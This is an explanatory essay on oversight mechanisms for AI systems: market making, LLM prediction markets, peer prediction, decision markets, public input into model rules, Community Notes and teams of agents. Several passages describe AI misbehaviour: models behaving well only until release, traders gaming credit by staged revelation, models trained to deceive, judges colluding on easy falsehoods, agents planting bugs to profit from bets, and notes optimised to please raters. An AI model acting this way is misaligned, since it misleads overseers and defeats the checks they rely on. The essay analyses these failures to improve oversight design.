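A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability she gave the actual outcome. The obvious rule, which pays p dollars for a probability of p, encourages exaggeration. Someone who thinks a claim is 70 percent likely would earn 58 cents on average by reporting 70 percent and 70 cents by reporting 100 percent. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) calls a scoring rule proper if no report earns more on average than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. The logarithmic rule, which pays ln(p), is strictly proper. Under it, the same forecaster would average −0.61 by reporting 70 percent, −0.69 by reporting 50 percent and −0.76 by reporting 90 percent.

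The economist Robin Hanson extended scoring rules to groups with the market scoring rule. Everyone works on one shared forecast, and anyone who changes it earns the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Repeating the current forecast earns nothing, and making it worse loses money.

Traders usually do this by buying shares from an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. Each share pays $1 if its outcome happens. If traders hold qᵢ shares in outcome i, the program uses the cost function

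C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

A trader who changes the share counts qᵢ pays the resulting increase in C. The price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b), which serves as the probability of that outcome. The constant b sets how much money it takes to move the price.

Suppose b is 100 and a claim is priced at 0.5. To move the price to 0.8, a trader must buy 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, shares, which cost 100 × (ln 5 − ln 2), or $91.60. She gains $47.00 if the claim is true and loses $91.60 if it is false. If she believes the claim is 70 percent likely, this trade would earn her $5.40 on average, but stopping at 0.7 would earn her $8.20. She does best by moving the price to her own belief. The market's operator subsidises these profits but can never lose more than 100 × ln 2, or $69.30, however many people trade.

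### Market making

Evan Hubinger turned this idea into a training method in *AI safety via market making* (2020). The price in his market is a forecast of what a person will believe. For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows:

1. One model, the market maker, forecasts the probability that the person will end up giving to "yes".
2. A second model, the trader, writes whatever it expects to move that forecast the most.
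3. The market maker reads this and makes a new forecast. The two models repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing or they reach a limit.
4. The person reads everything the trader wrote and states her own probability.
5. The market maker's reward depends on how close its forecasts were to the person's final answer, and the trader's on how far it moved the forecast at each step.

Suppose the question is whether the sales manager should accept the analysis that tested only one price. Early in training, the market maker might forecast a 90 percent chance that she accepts it. The trader points out that only one price was tested, and the forecast drops to 20 percent. After enough training, the market maker should start at 20 percent because it can predict the objection. The trader then has nothing left to reveal, and developers keep only the market maker.

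Hubinger claims that market making has two main advantages over debate. Debate compares the best arguments for two positions, while market making considers any argument that could change the person's mind. He also thinks market making protects better against models that behave well only until they are released, a strategy that requires planning beyond the current task. Debaters have to plan within a debate, so developers would need to check that their planning stops there. In market making, neither model needs to plan beyond a single step, and Hubinger expects that detecting whether a model plans ahead at all is easier than measuring how far ahead it plans.

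But the method also depends on this short-sightedness, because a trader that plans ahead could earn more credit by revealing its evidence in stages. Suppose the full evidence would move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7. A trader that reveals it all at once gets credit for a move of 0.2. One that reveals only the favourable half first, pushing the forecast to 0.9, and then reveals the rest gets credit for moves totalling 0.6.

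A commenter on the post objected that market making demands more of the person, because she has to reach the right conclusion from all the arguments, whereas a debate judge only has to choose between two arguments. Suppose she needs to find the sum of 1,024 numbers and can add only two at a time. Debaters can settle this in ten rounds of halving, as with the prime count, but the trader in market making would have to take her through all 1,023 additions.

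Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the market maker's forecasts for the two halves of the list, leaving her one sum to do. She would then rely on forecasts she can't check, and false ones could support each other. For example, the trader could justify "8 − 5 = 2" by quoting a forecast that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify that forecast by quoting "8 − 5 = 2". Hubinger's answer seems sound for arithmetic, where every sum rests on smaller sums, but it is often unclear what the smaller version of a research question is.

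Even if training works perfectly, the forecasts are still scored against a person's opinion. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments might convince that person more than true ones, as they might in debate.

### When language models trade

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version of market making on 16 language models, using questions about common misconceptions, general knowledge and ethics. In each run, the same model played both market maker and trader. The market maker gave a claim, its reasons and a probability, and the trader argued for whatever would shift that probability the most. The exchange stopped after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

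For the Qwen models, final answers were on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the market maker's first answers, depending on the question set. For the GPT and Llama models, the average change ranged from a 1-point loss to a 5-point gain. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8 percent higher than with debate.

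The final probability in this test was the market maker's own opinion, and the researchers used the true answers only to score it afterwards, not to settle the price. No person took part, and nobody trained the models on the results. The experiment therefore measured whether a model improves its answer after reading objections from a copy of itself. The market maker could make up to ten judgments, while the baseline was a single answer, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

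Several of the same researchers later ran a market that did pay out according to the correct answer. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B $100 each and had them trade under Hanson's rule, with b set to 100. The agents kept their winnings from one question to the next, so accurate traders gained influence. The market chose the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single agent, a difference that could be due to chance. Varying the number of agents from 5 to 40 made no clear difference.

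The ten agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues attribute much of this correlation to the stage in which developers train a model on judges' preferences. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger. It also made the models more accurate, so skipping it would not obviously produce a better market. Mixing two model families raised the equivalent number of independent forecasters to about 2.3.

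The agents in this experiment only stated their confidence, and a fixed rule turned it into a bet. They never learned from their profits, so the experiment did not test whether payment makes models honest. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) proposes a design in which models would learn from their payouts how much to stake on each prediction.

Markets should be more useful when traders know different things. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders private clues that together settled a yes-or-no question. In theory, trading should have revealed the answer in all four versions of the task. The median market priced the correct answer at almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the hard version, and 0.5 in the hardest, which is no better than a coin toss. The hardest version required each trader to work out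 what the others must have concluded from earlier trades.

Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The stronger models did better on the three easier versions but not on the hardest, where some prices that had strongly favored the wrong answer were now near 0.5. That is still an improvement for oversight, because people can at least tell not to rely on a price of 0.5. Letting the traders exchange messages did not make prices more accurate, and they usually told each other much less than they wrote in their private notes.

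### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Many oversight questions have no date by which a market could settle them. For example, nobody may ever learn whether a safety report's reasoning was sound. The simplest alternative to paying reviewers for correct answers is to pay two reviewers when they agree, but this can reward them for keeping quiet about problems.

Suppose 10 percent of reports are flawed and two reviewers check each report independently. Each reviewer thinks they see a flaw in 60 percent of the flawed reports and 5 percent of the sound ones. When a reviewer thinks they see a flaw, the report is 57 percent likely to be flawed, but there is only a 36 percent chance that the other reviewer thinks so too. A reviewer paid for agreement therefore has an incentive to call the report sound.

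Peer prediction fixes this by paying more for agreement that would otherwise be unlikely. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) describe in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, A's score for helping to predict B's report is

ln Pr(B's report | A's report) − ln Pr(B's report)

In the example, the two payment rules give a reviewer who has noticed a flaw these average rewards:

| Payment rule | If she reports a flaw | If she calls the report sound |
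|---|---|---|
| $1 for agreement | $0.36 | $0.64 |
| Peer prediction score | 0.24 | −0.10 |

With language models, a separate model called the expert estimates both probabilities. Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how reports relate to each other, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff. If beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the group is large and varied enough.

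They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive and retrained it using peer prediction scores as rewards. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters, and worked better than rewards from an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion. They argue that a weak expert has to rely more on the other answers, so a misleading answer worsens its predictions more noticeably.

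How well the scores track correct answers depends heavily on the expert and the subject, though. In one comparison, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. Across topics, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on problems with known answers, but this may not help much if the real questions come from a different subject.

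A related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, rewards an answer for being more common than people predicted. Each person gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. If 30 percent choose an answer that the group predicted only 20 percent would choose, each person who chose it earns ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, plus a score for the accuracy of their prediction. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used this method to train a small model not to give in to users' mistaken opinions. The model answered each question 64 times, and those answers served as the group.

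Before training, adding a user's opinion to a question changed the model's answer 23 percent of the time. After training, this fell to 4 percent, and accuracy on questions with an added opinion rose from 80 to 93 percent. The test had only 100 questions, and Mytsyk and colleagues trained each version once. The method is also limited as a tool for oversight because it draws out what the model already believes, including its mistakes.

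Srinivasan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a whole market. In their self-resolving market, traders arrive one at a time, and after each forecast there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. The last forecast then takes the place of the true outcome. If it gives the claim a probability of r, a trader who moved the price from p to p′ earns

b [r ln(p′/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))]

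When b is 100, a trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 earns $33.10 if the market closes at 0.9 and loses $22.30 if it closes at 0.5. The last few traders receive a flat fee because the market closes too soon after they trade for others' information to outweigh a false report.

The last trader has seen every earlier forecast, so she should know more than anyone before her. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if traders share the same starting beliefs and each trader's information is independent of the others', given the truth. Ten copies of one model would badly violate the independence condition. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such markets can be truthful only if traders share the same starting beliefs.

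*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical, comparing a self-resolving market to a bubble with no underlying value. It describes a market on scientific replications that the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The prices turned out to predict 75 percent of the results correctly, but the traders had expected real results to decide their pay, so this is not evidence for self-resolving markets.

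### Why agreed falsehoods can pay

These designs have equilibria other than honesty. If everyone calls every report sound, nobody can gain by being the only one to disagree. Newer methods discourage this by giving it zero reward. In training, however, when everyone gets zero reward, the model has nothing to learn from, so its behavior doesn't change. Two of Mytsyk and colleagues' training runs got stuck in this way.

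Payments also can't distinguish a group that tells the truth from one that always reports the opposite. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), several models judge another model's answers, and each judge's pay depends on how its verdicts compare with the others'. For each pair of judges, the method multiplies the number of answers both call right by the number both call wrong, then subtracts the product of the numbers of each kind of disagreement. It does this for two batches of answers and multiplies the results. If two judges agree that six answers in each batch are right and the other four are wrong, each batch scores 6 × 4 = 24, and the pair earns 24 × 24 = 576. If one judge reverses every verdict, each batch scores −24, and the pair still earns 576.

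Chen, Zhu and colleagues report accuracy gains of over 10 percent over existing methods, so their judges evidently did not reverse their verdicts. The researchers keep each judge close to its original behaviour, which is mostly truthful in an ordinary model. Mytsyk and colleagues also rely on models starting out mostly truthful. This is a reasonable defence against reversal, since a model would have to pass through mixed strategies that earn less reward before reaching it.

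This defence is weaker against judges that drift towards something easier to agree on. Suppose the two reviewers from the earlier example, who each reported a flaw 10.5 percent of the time, start reporting one whenever a report is among the longest 10.5 percent. They now always agree, and if the payment formula uses the frequencies of their actual answers, their average score rises from 0.03 to 0.34, although their answers no longer contain any information about flaws. The theorems exclude this by assuming that each reviewer has only one private observation to report.

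Deceptive models can also outnumber honest ones. Qiu and colleagues found that, with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception scored higher than honesty when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. A smaller expert was more resistant to this.

Developers could reduce all these risks by having people check a small random sample of the reports and attaching large rewards and penalties to the results. Reviewers who based their reports on length or reversed their verdicts would then lose money on the sample. But this works only for questions that people can check, and only if reviewers can't tell which questions those are.

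### Traders who want the wrong price

A trader may profit by misleading others first, even when the truth will come out. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) describes traders who delay their reports or make false ones to increase their pay. Suppose a trader knows that a claim priced at 0.5 is true. With b at 100, she would earn $68.30 by moving the price directly to 0.99. If she first pushes it down to 0.2 and others follow her to 0.1, she can then raise it to 0.99 and earn $137.60 overall. Her extra profit equals the others' loss from following her.

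Other traders care about the price for reasons outside the market. At the same b, lowering the price of a true claim from 0.8 to 0.2 costs $138.60. A company that wants to hide a fault in a valuable product would pay that. Setting b to a million would raise the cost to about $1.4 million, but the operator could then lose up to $693,000 on a single question. Self-resolving markets have a further weakness, because the last few traders earn a flat fee and lose nothing by lying.

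Hanson has argued that manipulators can make a market more accurate, because their losses attract informed traders who correct the price. This depends on those traders noticing the manipulation. In a field experiment cited by Galanis, Rasooly and Rozzi shifted prices at random in 817 markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) notes that the effect lasted especially in markets with few traders and little activity, and a market on one AI system's code may well be such a market.

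Begin and colleagues tested manipulation by telling some of their agents to bet against the truth. They compared the market with a group that exchanged arguments. With one malicious agent in ten, the discussion group was right 74.0 percent of the time and the market 67.6 percent. With nine in ten, the discussion group fell to 44.0 percent and the market only to 59.6 percent. The market did much better when the malicious agents followed a rule against trading when the consensus against them was strong, but an attacker with an outside reason to move the price might make those trades anyway.

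Some traders can also change the outcome, a problem that *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models. An AI agent that bets on a program failing could profit by planting a bug in it. Developers would have to keep agents from betting on work they can alter, although those agents may know the most about it.

### Forecasts that guide a decision

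In a decision market, people trade on the result of each available action, and the decision maker uses the prices to choose between them. For example, a developer choosing between two safety measures could run a market on whether each would work. The developer would then adopt the measure whose market has the higher price and refund the trades on the other, because nobody will learn whether it would have worked.

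This refund lets a trader profit from a bad decision. Suppose measure A has an 80 percent chance of working and is priced correctly at 0.8, while measure B has a 70 percent chance but is priced at only 0.4. A trader can't profit from A by trading honestly, and correcting B's price to 0.7 earns her nothing because the developer still chooses A. But if she also pushes A's price down to 0.6, the developer chooses B, the trades in A are refunded, and with b at 100 she earns $18.40 on average from B. *Carroll Mechanisms* credits Othman and Sandholm with showing that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can gain this way. A trader who does have a stake has even more reason to distort the price, and *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses that case.

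The prices can mislead even if every trader is honest. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a health measure that governments adopt only when many people are dying. A market may correctly forecast more deaths if the measure is adopted, even though the measure saves lives. Similarly, if developers add extra monitoring only to their most dangerous models, a market will forecast more incidents with monitoring than without it. A developer who took this difference to be the effect of monitoring would remove the monitoring.

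Choosing actions at random can fix both problems. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that traders have a reason to be honest if every action has some chance of being chosen and the payments take that chance into account. Random choice also breaks the link between the decision and the danger that prompted it. But the developer must sometimes take an action that the market forecasts to be worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. The less often this happens, the larger the payments must be. If the developer chooses an action 1 percent of the time, the payments for that action must be 100 times larger to give traders the same incentive, so a loss of $91.60 becomes $9,160. Random choice may be acceptable between two harmless tests, but few people would want a developer to release at random a model that the market had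 forecast to be dangerous.

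## Groups of people who set rules and check facts

Markets can help people find out what is true, but overseeing AI also involves deciding what it ought to do. No later event will settle whether a chatbot should share an opinion on abortion, for example. Agreement among the people affected is part of what makes a rule on such a question acceptable, whereas on a question of fact it is only evidence. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug, a thousand people approving it doesn't make it right, and their votes are informative only if they had some way of noticing the mistake. The jury theorem applies only to votes on questions of fact, since it assumes that one option is correct.

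### Public input into an AI system's rules

In Constitutional AI, an AI judge works from written principles, so the public can contribute by writing them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this with 1,002 US adults in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants generally had to vote on 30 before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also excluded requests that this kind of training can't meet, such as asking the AI to report illegal activity.

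Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the groups' rates of agreement to get its group-aware consensus:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 60 percent in the other scores 0.57, while one with 86 percent in both scores 0.74. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so every statement they kept had at least 72.3 percent support in each group. They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction for the AI judge, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

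Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. However, the researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. They also did not specify how to resolve conflicts between principles, which is often the hardest part of applying them.

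OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later project that asked people about examples instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and deferred or rejected others, but did not ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

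### Drafting statements that a group will accept

Polis can only find agreement on statements that somebody has submitted, but the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, writes new statements. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

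Each person first wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes, under a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The group then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used those criticisms to write new drafts for a final vote.

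Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were other participants, who had some training and could earn a bonus but were not professionals. Tessler and colleagues also measured the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. The gap grew by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five changes the gap by 40 points, so the average increase equals one person changing sides in every five discussions. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not move closer together.

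The Habermas Machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and in an analysis of the text, their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But the system does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a badly informed group may get a badly informed statement.

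### Who takes part and who frames the question

A group's agreement carries less authority if its members are poorly chosen. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial with them had produced poor data. They assumed this would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. That defence is weak, because the exclusion leaves a large part of the public with no say in rules that may affect them. Tessler and colleagues have a better defence, because they repeated their experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population and again found that groups moved closer together. But inviting a representative sample may not be enough. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical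 of AI.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective constitution is a form of majority rule. Requiring support from both groups partly answers this, but it protects only minorities that Polis identifies as a group. If 10 percent of each group oppose a statement and everyone else supports it, the statement scores 0.81 and passes easily.

The organisers also influence the result through the questions they ask. Seven of Huang and colleagues' 21 starting statements came from ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. They argue that these seven probably made little difference, since there were 275 statements in total and mainly the earliest voters would have seen the seven. That seems reasonable, though the organisers had more influence when they removed and merged statements. OpenAI concedes that its choice of prompts shaped the answers it received.

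An AI system that runs the discussion can steer it too. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people discussed how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitators shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points without significantly improving consensus. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because the discussion seemed more inclusive, but the discussions were no more equal by any measure in the study. This fits an objection by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, that people may trust an AI mediator because they wrongly think it is objective. Tessler and colleagues tested for steering and found no significant link between the slant of the system's statements and the direction people's views moved, although their test could have missed a small effect.

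Larger groups make these problems harder to detect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries of public comments tend to under-represent minority positions and are affected by the order of the comments. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, recognise that checking a summary of 1,000 opinions is a scalable oversight problem. They propose decomposing the task. Each of 100 tables of ten people would agree on a statement, then each of ten clusters of ten tables would do the same, and finally the whole group. People could inspect the statements at every level. But the experiments on book summaries suggest that a view held by one person at each table could disappear at the first step, even though 100 people share it.

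*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because most people don't have time to read and reply. Each person would then need to check that their representative had argued for what they believe.

### Fact-checking by people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses volunteers to check facts. They write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful or not. A simple majority would favour whichever political camp had more raters. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the feature's original name, describe a method that looks for notes with support from both camps. It predicts each rating, with 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", as

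μ + i_user + i_note + f_user × f_note

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_user is a particular rater's generosity. f_user and f_note represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two match. The program estimates these values from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics, but negative viewpoint values correspond roughly to the left and positive ones to the right. i_note is the note's appeal beyond what viewpoint and generosity explain. In the 2022 version, X showed a note to everyone if i_note was at least 0.40.

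Suppose eight left-leaning raters (f_user = −1) and two right-leaning ones (f_user = 1) rate two notes. For simplicity, μ is fixed at 0.2 and i_user at 0, and each note gets the two values that best fit its ratings.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" from left-leaning raters | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| "Helpful" from right-leaning raters | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Total "helpful" | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
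| Viewpoint, f_note | −0.50 | 0.24 |
| Score, i_note | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Shown on X | No | Yes |

Note B wins with fewer supporters because the two camps count equally, whatever their size. The score is close to the average of the camps' approval rates minus μ, which is (1 + 0)/2 − 0.2 = 0.30 for A and (0.5 + 1)/2 − 0.2 = 0.55 for B. The actual scores differ slightly from these because the program adds penalties to its prediction errors, 0.15 times the square of each i and 0.03 times the square of each f. The penalties matter most when only one camp has voted. If ten left-leaning raters all liked a note and nobody else had rated it, nobody could tell from the ratings alone whether it was good or merely partisan. The program would attribute most of the approval to a strongly left-leaning viewpoint, with f_note at about −0.67, because that adds a smaller penalty than a high i_note, so i_note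 would be only 0.13.

In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen by this method were 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22 percent for notes chosen by a rule requiring 84 percent approval. In a separate test on the live site, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or share the post. But *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that notes have typically appeared only after about 80 percent of a post's engagement has happened.

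### AI systems that write the notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, while people still do all the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown each day rose 86 percent in about a year. Their own system, Community Writer, produced 52 percent of the notes shown in June 2026 but used only 22 percent of the volunteers' ratings, partly because it withdraws notes whose early ratings are poor. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time.

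In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an earlier AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The AI was usually slower than people. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first. The AI notes therefore collected fewer ratings, and X showed 13 percent of them, compared with 18 percent of the human notes. But individual raters liked the AI notes better. On a scale from 0 to 100, left-leaning and neutral raters scored them about 10 points higher than the human notes, and right-leaning raters scored them about 1 point higher.

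Both studies measured what raters thought of the notes, not whether the notes were true. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 percent of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers and covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. Community Writer also learns from what people previously found helpful, which makes judge hacking possible. Raters tagged the notes from Li and Bakker's system as using neutral language and good sources, but a false note could also be neutral in tone and look well sourced.

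Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* objects that a project meant to give users power now depends on a tiny group of people who run bots. Miller and colleagues reply that volunteers still decide which notes appear. They add that 30 percent of posts with a published note have no AI-written proposal, so people still cover posts that the AI writers miss.

### When both camps are wrong

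Giving each camp an equal say also gives it something close to a veto. If the two right-leaning raters in the example rejected note B, its score would drop from 0.54 to 0.05. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the method on more than 15,000 simulated sets of ratings. In the worst cases, coordinated raters could suppress every helpful note they targeted while barely affecting the others.

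Wojcik and colleagues tried to limit the influence of bad raters by ignoring people whose ratings matched the eventual outcome less than 66 percent of the time. This and related filters removed about half of all raters. The 66 percent rule may keep out careless or malicious people, but it also penalises someone who is often right when most others are wrong, so a rater who notices an error that others miss has a reason to keep quiet, as do the reviewers paid for agreement.

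Opposing camps can correct each other's political biases, but not a mistake they share. A false note that convinced all ten raters in the example would score 0.78, close to the highest score possible. *Fact-check?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how the system errs, using 19,042 posts that users asked X's AI model, Grok, to check. Among posts that Grok judged true, about 1.6 percent carried a published note flagging them as misleading, and more than a third of those notes disputed only details or context. Among posts that Grok judged false, only about 7 percent had such a note. Grok makes mistakes too, but if its verdicts are even roughly right, Community Notes fails to reach agreement on a false post much more often than it publishes a note against a true one.

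## What teams of AI agents gain and where they fail

AI systems write many of the notes on Community Notes, but people still rate them. In a team of AI agents, the agents may do every job, including planning and checking the work. Typically, a coordinator divides up the task and workers carry out the parts. Each agent sees only its own instructions and history, so the team needs a shared memory, such as a database or a folder of files, where agents record what they have done. Some teams add reviewers, which must approve each part before the team accepts it.

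### What a team can add

Dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Anthropic published it in September 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but it leaves out steps that experts find obvious and relies on many earlier results. The agents wrote all of this out in about 13 million lines of the proof language Lean. People occasionally told them what to work on next but wrote none of the mathematics.

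In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents' first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. Agents could use these links to choose what to prove next. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early.

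This task suited a team because it split into about 29,500 smaller theorems, and Lean could check each proof no matter which agent wrote it. A mistake in one part could not spread unnoticed to the rest. Lean doesn't check whether a theorem means what people intended, so Anthropic also used a program to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library.

Larger teams can work faster. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing them. They used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes, and wrote a third as many tokens as the first team. But the second team also had a newer model, a list of 59 intermediate milestones, and 47 results from the first proof, so it is unclear how much of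 the speed came from the extra agents.

Adding agents saves less and less time if some steps have to wait for others. If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence, a team of n agents can finish at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as a single agent. When s is 5 percent, 100 agents can be about 17 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents just under 20 times.

Agents can also work together on unsolved problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI had some groups of agents try to prove that the equations always behave well and others try to prove that they don't. It then used the most useful ideas from each group in new instructions. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about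 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens.

The writer Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that swarms of agents add little. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't show whether he is right, because the agents had advantages besides their number. They ran on an unreleased model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further-trained version during the effort. They also received the solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to produce 130 billion tokens, so the group saved time if the proof needed that many tokens. But a far smaller group using the same model might also have found the proof.

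Controlled comparisons are less favourable to teams. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites work by Jiawei Xu and colleagues in which a single agent often matched a team of copies of the same model. It also cites a study by Yubin Kim and colleagues, which tested 260 configurations and found that coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps must be done in order.

### When organisation beats ability

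Organisation helps most when no agent has all the information. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested this with a puzzle that had 12 possible answers and 16 clues. Each worker received a few clues and wrote them down, and the system checked these copies against the originals. Correct entries went into a shared table, which a final model used to answer. Groups of three workers were right 26 percent of the time when each worker saw two clues, and 96 percent of the time when each saw four. When four workers covered all 16 clues, the group was always right.

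This group, which used an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 58 percentage points higher than a 70-billion-parameter model that made the same number of calls but had no such system for combining clues. The larger model reasoned better, but some clues never reached it.

To test whether the organisation itself caused the gains, Han ran the same procedures with the useful signal removed. If organisation improves performance by τ⁺ when the signal works and by τ⁻ when it is broken, the part due to the signal is τ⁺ − τ⁻. Subtracting τ⁻ excludes gains that come merely from extra steps or longer instructions. In one test, a false clue entered the table because it had the right format and only the format was checked. Checking it against the original clue raised accuracy by 50 points. In another, several reports repeated the same wrong hint, and voting and discussion preserved the error.

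These are artificial puzzles and the main models are old. Han also found that organisation loses its advantage when a stronger model can combine the evidence by itself, or when nobody can check the reports. The second limit matters more for oversight, because people most need help with work they can't check.

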